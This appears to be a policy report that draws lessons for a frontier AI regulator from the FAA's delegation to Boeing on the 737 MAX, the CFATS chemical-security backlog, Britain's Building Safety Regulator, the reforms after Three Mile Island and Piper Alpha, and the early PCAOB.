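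They approved much of the work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. The FAA also left them the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS acted on readings from one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

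An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The FAA had handed the decision to Boeing without understanding its importance, partly because Boeing had not clearly explained how much the system had changed.

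The House Transportation Committee was harsher in its final report (2020), concluding that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that its employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest. In 2013, for example, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

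Not everyone blamed delegation itself. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the certification system effective overall and recommended improving it rather than replacing it. Airliners had become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating more and more, so delegation can't have failed completely. Taking all the work back would also have required many engineers the FAA did not have.

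Congress kept delegation but tightened it in a law of December 2020, which requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it, forbids companies to interfere with them, and gives them FAA advisers to consult. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine the assumptions behind new critical features before it delegates decisions about them. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation against these individuals harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. It returned part of that power in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

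A licensed verifier would be more independent than Boeing's employees, since the developer could not promote it or lay it off. But the FAA had decades of experience and many engineers, and still did not notice which decision it should have kept; an AI regulator would start with far less. A verifier might approve a developer's monitoring for agents that only write code, and a month later the developer might give the same agents access to its networks. The seven-day duty to correct an earlier finding would not help if the verifier did not know about the change. The regulator should therefore require developers to tell it and the verifier before giving agents significantly more access, and should employ at least a few people who can recognise when such a change matters.

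## What happens when a new regulator has too few staff?

A new regulator that lacks qualified staff can often write its rules on time and collect plans from companies, but it may take years to judge those plans. This happened to an American programme for securing chemical plants and to Britain's Building Safety Regulator. Both became much faster once they reorganised their reviews. It is harder to tell how much safer the sites and buildings they approved became.

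### Eighteen standards and no approvals

In late 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department published the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in April 2007, roughly on time. The FRONTIER Act would allow about the same amount of time for its first rules.

CFATS had 18 standards, on subjects such as perimeter security, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. The law barred the department from requiring any particular measure. A plant that had to keep vehicles out could string cables between concrete blocks, or rely on boulders, a steep bank or a stream. This freedom suited the plants, but a reviewer had to decide whether a particular stream would keep vehicles out as well as a particular fence, and make similar judgements on up to 17 other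 standards.

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the approval process. Any site that held more than a set amount of one of 322 chemicals filled in an online questionnaire. A site that looked dangerous then sent in an assessment of its own weaknesses, and the department placed it in one of four risk tiers. The site then wrote a security plan. If the plan looked adequate on paper, the department authorised it, sent inspectors to the site and decided whether to approve the plan. Later inspections would check whether the site had done what it promised.

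About 40,000 sites filled in the questionnaire, and the department judged about 4,500 of them high-risk. By March 2012, nearly five years after the rules came out, it had received about 4,200 security plans. It had authorised 55 of them and approved none, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2013), the record of a hearing that month.

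### The memo of November 2011

Penny Anderson and David Wulf took over the division that ran CFATS in July 2011. That November they gave their superiors a memo on what had gone wrong, and it leaked to the press a few weeks later.

Many of the faults began with hiring. The division had recruited people before it knew what their jobs would involve, so some had the wrong skills, and some supervisors had apparently got their jobs through personal connections. The division had also bought equipment that its chemical inspectors did not need. It had spent millions of dollars on training contracts without teaching anyone to carry out a compliance inspection, and it had not yet decided what such an inspection should cover.

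The reviews of security plans were no better. Reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan as a whole, so they treated the 18 standards as a checklist, contrary to the spirit of the law. In late 2011 the division tried a more flexible method, in which specialists read their parts of each plan one after another. But the thousands of plans then all went to the same quality reviewer.

Rand Beers, the senior official responsible, told the hearing that the department had made the hiring and equipment mistakes because it set up the programme so quickly. The memo blamed Congress for an "impractical pace". Dan Lungren, the Republican who chaired the hearing, replied that the six months had expressed urgency and were not really a hard deadline. The rush probably explains the hasty hiring, but it hardly explains why inspectors still had no procedures in 2012. Turnover at the top may explain more,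 since the division had eight directors from 2006 to early 2013, according to Homeland Security Today's *CFATS Program Suffers from Poor Workplace Environment, IG Says*. The department's Inspector General also found that pressure to launch the programme had led the division to rely on contractors, as Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reported.

The division lacked the right skills and a settled idea of what its staff should do, more than it lacked people. By March 2012 it had filled 102 of its 108 field inspector posts, and the department devoted about $442 million to CFATS between 2007 and 2012. If the division had simply hired more inspectors, more of them would probably have had nothing to inspect yet.

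Caldwell (2012), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, cautions that the memo gave the views of the senior officials who wrote it, and other officials found it too negative. More than 1,600 sites had got rid of their listed chemicals, and more than 700 had cut their stocks enough to escape the high-risk category. Officials believed that the new rules had prompted many of these changes. The department had also sent formal orders to 66 sites that were late with their plans, and all 66 complied. So CFATS changed companies' practices before the department had approved any plans, but mostly in ways that an official could check without much expertise, such as no longer keeping chlorine at a plant.

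Congress knew little about the problems until the leak. Lungren complained that his committee had held numerous hearings and briefings on CFATS without learning of them. A regular count of approved plans would have revealed the worst ones.

### Clearing the backlog

In April 2013, GAO counted about 3,120 plans that the division had not begun to review. Officials expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so clearing the backlog would take roughly seven to nine years. That estimate was optimistic, since they had approved only 18 plans in the second half of 2012.

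Two years later, the backlog was down to 929 plans and the division was approving 80 to 100 a month. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated that the division could clear the rest in 9 to 12 months. As late as February 2015, the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015) had predicted that some sites would probably wait at least several more years.

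The division had made the most important change in July 2012, when it began having specialists in physical security, cybersecurity, chemicals and policy read each plan at the same time. If they found a gap, they returned the plan at once and sent an inspector to help the site fix it. Earlier reviewers had read the whole plan before sending anything back. Inspectors also joined the reviews at headquarters. Over the next two years the division introduced new case-management software, clearer guidance and smaller inspection teams, and it reused documents from companies that owned several sites.

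Having specialists read a plan at the same time mainly shortens the wait for that plan. Suppose each of four specialists needs a week for their part, and a plan waits three weeks on each desk before work starts. The review takes 16 weeks if they work one after another and four if they work at the same time. But each plan still requires four weeks of work in total, so the specialists can't finish more plans in a year unless they also waste less effort. Returning weak plans early and no longer sending everything to one person probably did more to raise the monthly total.

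The workload also shrank, as about 600 of the 3,500 sites left the programme between January 2013 and April 2015. The division also approved plans without settling one awkward requirement, a check of employees' names against a terrorist database. The changes that officials credited did not include a large increase in staff. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the division had kept no data on how long the old reviews took.

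Inspectors went back to check whether sites had carried out their approved plans. Of the first 69 sites with completed reports, 34 had missed the deadline for at least one promised measure. Inspectors recommended a second visit to 13 of these sites. They recommended a penalty or formal order for only one, and their superiors decided against it. The sites needed between three weeks and a year of extra time, and the division had no written procedure for following up with them. Some of the lapses may have been minor, and helping a cooperative plant can work better than fining it. Still, the plants had chosen these measures themselves and usually had six to twelve months to put them in place.

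The department may also have been inspecting the wrong sites. GAO estimated that more than 2,700 sites, 44% of those that could release a toxic cloud, had misreported how far the danger would spread. The department did not check the reported distance for sites it had not classed as high-risk for a toxic release, so it could have missed some very dangerous plants. GAO (2018) found that inspections had progressed well by then, but that the department still did not evaluate how far they reduced sites' vulnerability. Congress let the programme lapse in 2023.

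### Britain's Building Safety Regulator

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created the Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023 the regulator has controlled building work on England's "higher-risk" buildings. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) defines these as buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain at least two homes.

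A new tower passes through three checkpoints, called gateways. The first is part of planning permission. At gateway 2 the regulator examines the detailed design before work can start, and at gateway 3 it checks the finished building before anyone moves in. Gateway 2 also applies to work on existing towers, including the replacement of dangerous cladding and many ordinary refurbishments.

The regulations give the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks to decide on work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. In July 2025 the average wait was 36 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026). That November, decisions on repairs to unsafe buildings were taking 44 weeks, more than five times the eight-week limit.

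A House of Lords committee published a critical report on the delays in December 2025. The committee warned that they had made tall housing much less viable to build and had left residents in unsafe flats for longer. It cited unclear guidance for applicants and a shortage of building inspectors and fire engineers, and called for a simpler process for minor works. The regulator mostly blamed incomplete applications, though Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025) reports that it also cited a lack of specialist staff.

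Incomplete applications are common. Between May and August 2026, 300 of the 640 applications that left the system were invalid or withdrawn, according to FIS (2026), a trade body for interior fit-out firms. But 257 of the 300 were for refurbishments and only 19 for remediation, so invalid paperwork can't be the main reason remediation approvals took 34 weeks. An application can pass the first check and still be poor, and the regulator says well-prepared ones move about 50% faster. But even if better preparation had halved the wait, remediation approvals would still have taken 17 weeks, about twice the legal limit.

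Much of the delay arose because the regulator had been assembling a team of specialists from outside bodies for each application, which could take months. In August 2025 it set up an Innovation Unit for new buildings, with its own team of inspectors, engineers and regulatory staff. It also sent batches of other applications to outside experts and gave applicants account managers. In January 2026 it left its parent body, the Health and Safety Executive, but gained no new powers.

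In October 2025 the Building Safety Regulator predicted that it would decide 77 of its 91 oldest new-build cases by the end of November, but by 24 November it had decided 29. By late February only three remained, though Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026) notes that the regulator had moved 18 into a new category for complex cases.

The later results are better. A year after the Innovation Unit opened, the median wait for approval of a new building had fallen from 43 weeks to 22, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%* (2026). The table's 2026 data are the Building Safety Regulator's own, published in its *Building control approval application data* (2026) and reported by FIS, NFRC (2026) and the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026).

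| Twelve weeks to | Valid applications approved | Typical wait, new buildings | Typical wait, remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2026 | 71% | 22 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 1 August 2026 | 82% | 22 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 1 November 2026 | 92% | 20 weeks | 32 weeks |

The regulator still misses its legal deadlines by a wide margin. Its queue grew from 1,367 live applications in May to 1,706 on 5 October, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). Developers hurried to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October, but the regulator counted only 93 such applications, less than a third of the increase. In the twelve weeks to May, the regulator received 740 applications and closed 621. Closing 19% more would have kept the queue steady, so a fairly small change in productivity can determine whether a backlog grows or shrinks.

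The regulator also reformed its reviews of new buildings first and introduced a plan for remediation only in April 2026. Starting with new buildings helped get homes built, but people already live in the buildings with dangerous cladding. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reports that the number of blocks being monitored for possible work had reached 4,697. The regulator is probably not to blame for that increase, which depends largely on how many unsafe buildings officials find, but its long reviews keep residents waiting.

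The rise in the approval rate for new buildings, from 39% in August 2025 to 95% in autumn 2026, is also hard to interpret. Account managers may have helped applicants fix their designs, or reviewers may have become less strict. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* (2026) reports that Charlie Pugsley, the acting chief executive, insists faster decisions will never compromise safety. Outsiders can't yet check this, because by November 2026 no new building approved at gateway 2 had reached its final assessment, and the regulator had promised but not yet published data on enforcement. Half of the first chemical plants to have a compliance inspection had fallen behind on their plans, so it would be unwise to assume that builders will do much better.

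### Premature load bearing

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock study why government reforms fail, mostly in poorer countries. In *Building State Capability* (2017) they describe "premature load bearing", in which an institution takes on heavy duties before it can handle them. Those duties can then keep it from becoming more capable. Staff who can't do the job learn to look as if they are doing it, and actual practice increasingly departs from official procedure. The natural remedy is to start with lighter duties and add more as the institution copes.

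This claim is stronger than saying that overloaded offices are slow, because it implies that early overload does lasting damage. The history of CFATS up to 2012 fits it fairly well. The rush led the division to hire the wrong people and rely on contractors, and these problems took years to fix. Meanwhile, the department described the programme to Congress as up and running.

The recovery fits that account less well. The division more than doubled its rate of approvals within two years under the same 18 standards, and the law that renewed the programme in December 2014 added duties. The damage was expensive, but the division could reverse it without stopping to rebuild, although it did lighten its load by postponing the terrorist check.

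In Britain there is less sign that the load harmed the regulator itself. Its trouble looks more like an ordinary queue, made worse by an awkward way of assembling teams, and it improved once the regulator changed that. Parliament could still have spared the regulator much work by leaving minor refurbishments with local inspectors for the first few years, since refurbishments still made up 54% of gateway 2 decisions in the autumn of 2026.

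Premature load bearing is also hard to disprove, because any new agency that fails can be called overloaded and any that succeeds can be called strong enough. The idea is useful only if someone estimates an agency's capacity beforehand. Suppose a trial on ten chemical plants had shown that each plan took 40 hours to review. Four thousand plans would then need 160,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people at 1,600 hours each. The department could have made this calculation before asking thousands of sites for plans.

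A lighter start would have had a drawback if it had delayed the removal of dangerous chemicals. But the department could still have sent the questionnaire to all 40,000 sites, then waited to request plans from the lower tiers until it had approved some from the 117 sites in the top tier. Instead, it began with the top tier in 2009 and moved on to the others before it had approved any plans.

### Thousands of sites or six developers

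A long queue is much less likely for an AI regulator. If six frontier developers each submitted one plan for each of eight practice areas, the regulator would have 48 plans to review rather than 4,000. The chemical division could have approved 48 plans in two months, even at the slow rate it expected in 2013. The AI Office also has about 40 people for a handful of frontier developers, while CFATS had one post for every 18 or 19 high-risk sites.

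But the small number of developers also rules out some of the remedies. The chemical reviewers got faster partly because they saw hundreds of plans and could reuse documents from companies with several sites. An AI regulator would have few similar cases to learn from. If a review of agent containment took 20 weeks, the developer might have moved to a new model before it ended. A bad review would also matter more than it does for one of thousands of chemical plants, because a single frontier developer may be a sixth of the industry.

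The harm from a slow regulator also depends on what companies may do while they wait. Chemical plants kept operating, so the delay left them less secure, while British builders had to stop, which held up new homes and kept people in unsafe flats. A law that made developers wait for approval of a safety case would work like gateway 2. A 20-week wait would be very expensive for a developer, and an understaffed regulator would come under heavy pressure to approve the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act is closer to CFATS. Developers could normally carry on while officials read their documents, so hardly anyone outside the regulator would have a reason to notice that it had fallen behind.

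## What followed the sweeping orders after Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha?

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plants had to change their staffing, training, equipment and emergency planning at the same time. They made about 99% of the changes within twelve years. In the first few years, though, the orders came so quickly that the regulator's senior staff worried about the effect on safety. After the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, Britain made fewer demands and left most of the engineering to the companies. Both industries probably became safer, but it is hard to say how much the orders contributed.

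### The orders after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, cooling water escaped through a stuck valve in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and interrupted the emergency cooling, and part of the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could already order changes at any plant. It had about 3,000 staff in the 1980s, so it was far better equipped than the chemical security division or Britain's Building Safety Regulator. The accident gave it political backing and a long list of recommendations, many of them from a commission that President Carter appointed.

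After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued its orders in stages. Between April and July 1979 it sent plants nine bulletins, which the NRC's *Task II.K* describes as part of an effort to prepare plants for similar accidents. Later that year it told every operating plant to start on a list of short-term changes as soon as possible and to commit to a schedule within 30 days.

The NRC followed with a full action plan in May 1980. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists the plan's tasks, which ranged from control-room design and operator training to public information and the NRC's own management. That November, NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), known as NUREG-0737, gathered the requirements the commissioners had approved so far. Among other things, plants had to build an emergency centre, review the whole layout of the control room and have an engineer available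 on every shift to advise the operators.

The NRC dealt with the most urgent matters first, but it did not really rank the rest. According to GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), the NRC told a congressional subcommittee in 1983 that it had not worked out how much each new requirement mattered to a plant's overall safety. Nor had it compared costs and benefits in a uniform way. It later ranked many unresolved issues by risk and cost, but by then plants were already working through the approved list.

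### Eleven years of work

*Implementation of the TMI Action Plan* (Taylor, 1990) reports that by December 1990 US plants had finished all but 180 of the 13,863 plan items that applied to them. The plan had 172 possible items for each of the country's 114 licensed reactors, or 19,608 in total, and an average of about 122 applied to each reactor.

That rate of compliance is remarkable for such a broad programme, though it slightly overstates progress because a revised procedure counts the same as a redesigned control room. Only about a quarter of the reactors had finished everything. Most of the remaining items were laborious: 64 were control-room reviews, and 47 concerned computer displays that show operators the state of the plant at a glance. NRC had needed to explain both subjects further in a supplement to its *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*. Another 11 concerned instruments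 for detecting whether the core had enough cooling water; the operators at Three Mile Island had failed to realise that theirs did not.

A regulator that reported only the total number of open items would have made the remaining danger look larger than it was. Of the 180 items, 49 were at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant whose three reactors had been out of operation since the mid-1980s. NRC's *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Plants* (1993) counted 61 items still open by December 1993, 34 of them at two of the Browns Ferry reactors.

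After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed itself less than it changed the plants. NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) reviews each recommendation ten years after the accident. The president's commission had wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but the NRC still had five. The commission had also wanted a permanent outside committee to watch over the regulator and the industry. Carter set one up in March 1980, but the government abolished it after it reported in July 1981.

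The NRC did make some internal changes. It started rating each company's performance in 1980, put resident inspectors at every site and reorganised its offices in 1987. The NRC assessed its own work in its ten-year review, so the parts about what it had not done are perhaps the most reliable.

### Too many orders at once

In 1981 senior NRC officials met their counterparts at 12 electricity companies and concluded that the pace of new requirements had created "a potential safety problem of unknown dimensions". Some companies had put off major maintenance because they needed the same people and money to meet the NRC's deadlines. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem, except that here the neglected work was also safety work.

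The water-level instruments show what can happen when a regulator sets a deadline before anyone has a solution. In 1980 the NRC required them at one common type of reactor by January 1982, without knowing whether they were technically feasible. By the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 reactors had installed them, but none of the instruments was in use. Leaks in the equipment forced a ten-day shutdown at one plant. Two members of the NRC's advisory committee warned that to rely on an ambiguous reading of the water level was "to play with fire". Still, the NRC's top staff official reviewed the requirement in 1982 and concluded that it would bring substantial safety benefits, so its only flaw may well have been the timetable.

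Companies that acted promptly sometimes had to spend more as a result. In January 1980 the NRC told plants to put their emergency centres within a mile of the reactor, but that November it wanted them more than five miles away. Two companies that had already built theirs then had to spend $2 million to $3 million at each plant on extra radiation protection, which a slower company could have avoided.

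One rule from before Three Mile Island reduced safety. From 1977 the NRC wanted plants to test their emergency diesel generators by bringing them to full power within ten seconds, which GAO compares to starting a car and immediately driving it at motorway speed. If a generator failed too often, the plant had to test it more frequently, up to once every three days. The tests wore the generators out, and NRC officials came to think the testing was making them less reliable.

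Other rules accounted for more of the expense than the action plan, however. In a survey of 35 of the older reactors, companies reported spending an average of about $58 million per reactor on NRC requirements by the end of 1982. Only about $15 million of this was for changes related to Three Mile Island. The rest was for other rules issued over the years, on subjects such as fire and earthquakes. The industry's figures also included the cost of bringing plants into line with rules that already applied to them, which made up about 35% of the spending at seven reactors that GAO examined.

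### How staff imposed requirements

Backfitting means imposing a new requirement on a plant that is already running or under construction. Since 1970 the NRC's rules had allowed it when a change would give "substantial additional protection". The NRC and its predecessor had formally used this power only once, in 1973. Otherwise, staff issued guides, bulletins and letters that were officially optional, or raised questions during a review. The NRC's top staff official said there were as many as 87 ways to send a plant a new requirement.

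Companies usually gave in because they needed the NRC's permission to start a new plant, or to restart one after refuelling. One company spent more than $260,000 a day on replacement electricity while its plant was shut. At that rate, half a day's delay cost more than a disputed $100,000 instrument. Two companies installed instruments of about this price to measure boron, a chemical that helps control the reaction. The NRC later decided that the danger these instruments guarded against was not significant.

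This informal power helps explain how the NRC got so much done. It also made it easy for one engineer to impose a requirement without considering what else the plant had to do that year. An AI regulator that could withhold permission for a release would have much the same power, and its staff could easily come to use it the same way.

In October 1981 the NRC set up the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior managers, to screen demands that applied to many plants. Staff had to estimate how much risk a proposal would remove, what it would cost and how it ranked against other safety work. By the end of 1984 the committee had looked at 103 items:

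| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 12 |
| Approved after changes | 55 |
| Rejected | 7 |
| Returned for more work | 10 |
| No decision needed | 19 |

The committee's chairman said that it had never held up a necessary safety measure. He had an interest in saying so, but the figures also suggest that the committee mostly improved proposals rather than blocking them. In one case it stopped a change to valves that would have made them more reliable in an accident but less reliable the rest of the time.

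NRC staff often bypassed the review. The agency's internal auditors found at least 16 requirements that had skipped it. In another case, staff informally imposed on one plant a requirement that the committee had already rejected twice. Sometimes they labelled a general demand as specific to one plant, then repeated it at the next. Some thought they were only enforcing existing rules. In 1985 the auditors examined 22 new requirements for individual plants and found that the companies, not NRC staff, had been the first to identify every one as a backfit.

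A new rule of October 1985 properly defined "backfit" to cover new interpretations by staff as well as new regulations, and required an analysis of each backfit's benefits and costs. GAO thought that the main elements of a good system were now in place but that it was too early to know whether staff would follow them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC, argued that such hurdles would keep plants from learning from experience. It challenged the rule in court, and in 1987 the judges struck it down because it left room for the NRC to weigh costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. The 1988 version forbids this and lets the NRC consider costs only for improvements beyond adequate protection. This seems a sensible compromise, although much depends on what the NRC regards as adequate.

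In May 1983 the NRC and the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa agreed on a more practical remedy, a five-year schedule that combined the regulator's demands with the plant's own maintenance and refuelling. They based it on the staff the plant had and adjusted it every six months. Both sides could then see what a new demand would delay and discuss whether the delay was wise. An AI regulator could make a similar schedule with each frontier developer, though five years would be far too long.

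### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had good reason, since another accident anywhere in the country might have closed all their plants. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades it gives the plants, but it shares them with the heads of the companies, who find it embarrassing to come last. Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, partly because the industry's insurer requires it.

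INPO also took over much of the work of reforming training. According to NRC, INPO accredits each plant's training programme, candidates must complete it before taking the NRC's licensing exam, and the NRC monitors the accreditation closely. The NRC could therefore change how the whole industry trained its operators without approving every course itself.

INPO's influence had limits. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a blunt letter about the company's management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's private inspectors had noticed the problems earlier, but the company didn't deal with them until the NRC used its power to close the plant. This supports Fathom's argument that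 private verifiers of AI developers need stronger public powers behind them.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas liquids leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The explosion wrecked the control room. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to send oil and gas through pipelines connected to Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 men. Most died from smoke, many while waiting for instructions in the living quarters.

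Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations: 57 for the regulator to carry out, 40 for the operators, eight for the industry as a whole and one for the owners of rescue ships. The government accepted all of them.

The Department of Energy had both promoted oil production and policed its safety. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the fire, and Cullen thought their inspections too superficial to be of much use. In April 1991 the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated most other workplaces and had some experience with safety reports for chemical plants on land.

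Some changes came before the main reform. In 1989, while the inquiry was still sitting, the government required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines leading to platforms. Cullen also asked operators to study the dangers of fire, smoke and evacuation immediately, before Parliament changed the law. The main reform required operators to write safety cases. The regulations took effect in May 1993 and gave operators until that November to submit one for every existing platform. From November 1995, no platform could operate unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

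An operator had to show that it had identified the major hazards on its platform, that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and that its management could control them. It also had to provide a refuge where the crew could survive long enough to escape. It could choose whether to do this with stronger walls, better ventilation or a different layout. In 1995 and 1996 the government replaced many of the older, more detailed rules with broader goals. Operators had therefore spent several years studying their own risks before most of the new general rules arrived.

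The Health and Safety Executive finished accepting the safety cases by the deadline. It was much faster than the chemical security division, but that doesn't prove that all the cases were good. Everyone involved knew that rejecting many of them would have shut down a large part of Britain's oil production.

Later inspections suggest that some of the improvement wore off. Between 2004 and 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. The regulator had accepted the operators' safety cases, but some operators had let the equipment those cases relied on deteriorate. The paperwork also took up much time. The original regulations made operators resubmit each case every three years, and the government dropped this requirement in 2005, partly so that inspectors could spend less time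 reading and more time offshore.

### The two programmes compared

| | Three Mile Island | Piper Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | About 122 items per reactor | 106 recommendations, more than half of them for the regulator |
| Who designed the solutions | Often the NRC, sometimes in detail | Mostly the operators |
| Staffing | An established regulator with about 3,000 staff | A regulator new to offshore work, which had to recruit specialists |
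| Order | Urgent bulletins, then most other changes together | Valves and urgent studies, then safety cases, then new general rules |
| Time from accident | 99% of items after less than 12 years | All existing platforms' safety cases accepted after about seven years |

The last row makes Britain look better than it should, because the NRC counted changes that plants had made, while the Health and Safety Executive accepted documents, some of which described work operators still had to do or keep up. The first row is also slightly unfair to the NRC, because a single safety case could lead an operator to make dozens of changes that nobody outside the company needed to list.

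The more useful difference is who had to design the safety measures. The NRC had to know enough to specify a water-level instrument, and it didn't. The Health and Safety Executive only had to judge whether an operator's refuge would work. That also took expertise, but the operator could choose something it was able to build. Leaving the design to the company made a single mistake by the regulator less likely to spread to every site, though it also made weak solutions harder to notice.

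In both cases, the urgent orders look better than the general rush that followed Three Mile Island. Requiring a shut-off valve on a pipeline is a narrow demand with a known solution. Requiring a developer to extend its existing monitoring to its internal tests would be similar, but safeguards that nobody has built yet would need more time.

### Did either industry become safer?

American nuclear plants ran better afterwards. The average reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the late 1990s. Each shutdown stresses the plant and relies on safety systems that might fail, so the shutdown rate is a reasonable proxy for risk. By 1989 the NRC was crediting part of the decline to improvements it had sought in equipment outside the main safety systems. But companies lose money whenever a reactor stops, so they would have wanted fewer shutdowns anyway.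 Newer plants, better computers and years of experience must also have helped.

The NRC and INPO still missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. A few months earlier, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the NRC let the company run it for several more weeks. Resident inspectors and better-trained operators had not prevented the damage, and the case suggests that the NRC had become too reluctant to impose costs on a company.

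Critics also say that the NRC leaves known dangers unresolved for years. In 2012 it formally took up the risk that an upstream dam might fail and flood a nuclear plant. Six years later, only 13.1% of the affected reactors had made the necessary changes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Safety Dashbored*. This suggests that the NRC found it harder to get changes made when there had not just been an accident at an American plant. The dam issue was unrelated to the Three Mile Island plan, so it is weak evidence about whether that plan worked.

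Severe accidents are too rare to settle whether the orders reduced the risk. American reactors had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and they have run for well over 4,000 since without another accident as severe. If the risk per reactor had stayed the same, the chance of the one severe accident falling in the first 400 reactor-years would be less than one in ten, so the risk probably did go down. The same calculation is much less conclusive for Piper Alpha. Britain had produced oil or gas offshore for about 21 years before the fire and has done so for about 38 years since. With a constant risk per year, the chance of a single disaster falling in the first period would be about 36%, or somewhat lower because there were fewer platforms in the early years.

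Even if the risk fell, these figures can't separate the effect of the orders from that of the accidents themselves. Managers might have improved training and maintenance after the accidents without being told to. Measuring the regulator's contribution would require similar facilities whose managers were reacting to the same accident but received no orders, and both regulators applied their demands to the whole industry. The NRC could have learned more by imposing a few of the less urgent requirements on half of its plants a year earlier than on the rest. An AI regulator would learn much less from doing this because there are only six frontier developers.

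The closest thing to a control group is the American offshore industry, which included many of the same companies but operated without safety cases. The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that, from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. This favours the European approach, but the figures mostly reflect ordinary workplace accidents rather than explosions, and American and European waters differ in much more than their rules on safety cases.

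## How did new supervisors change audit firms and banks?

The new supervisors in auditing and banking had to oversee a few large firms that knew more about the work than they did, as a frontier AI regulator would. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspected America's four largest audit firms within a year of opening, and investors seem to have trusted company accounts more once full inspections began. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, after spending a year examining them. These supervisors' effects are easier to measure than those of the orders to nuclear plants and oil platforms, because some auditors were inspected earlier than others and some never were.

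### An inspectorate built in a year

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Until then, audit firms had inspected one another, usually every three years, and the profession had written its own standards. The board is a private nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

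The PCAOB started work in January 2003 with eight people in an office without working phones. It had about 140 staff a year later, according to a board member's speech (PCAOB, 2004), and about 190 by May 2004, according to the PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*. The AI Office had 145 people two years after it opened.

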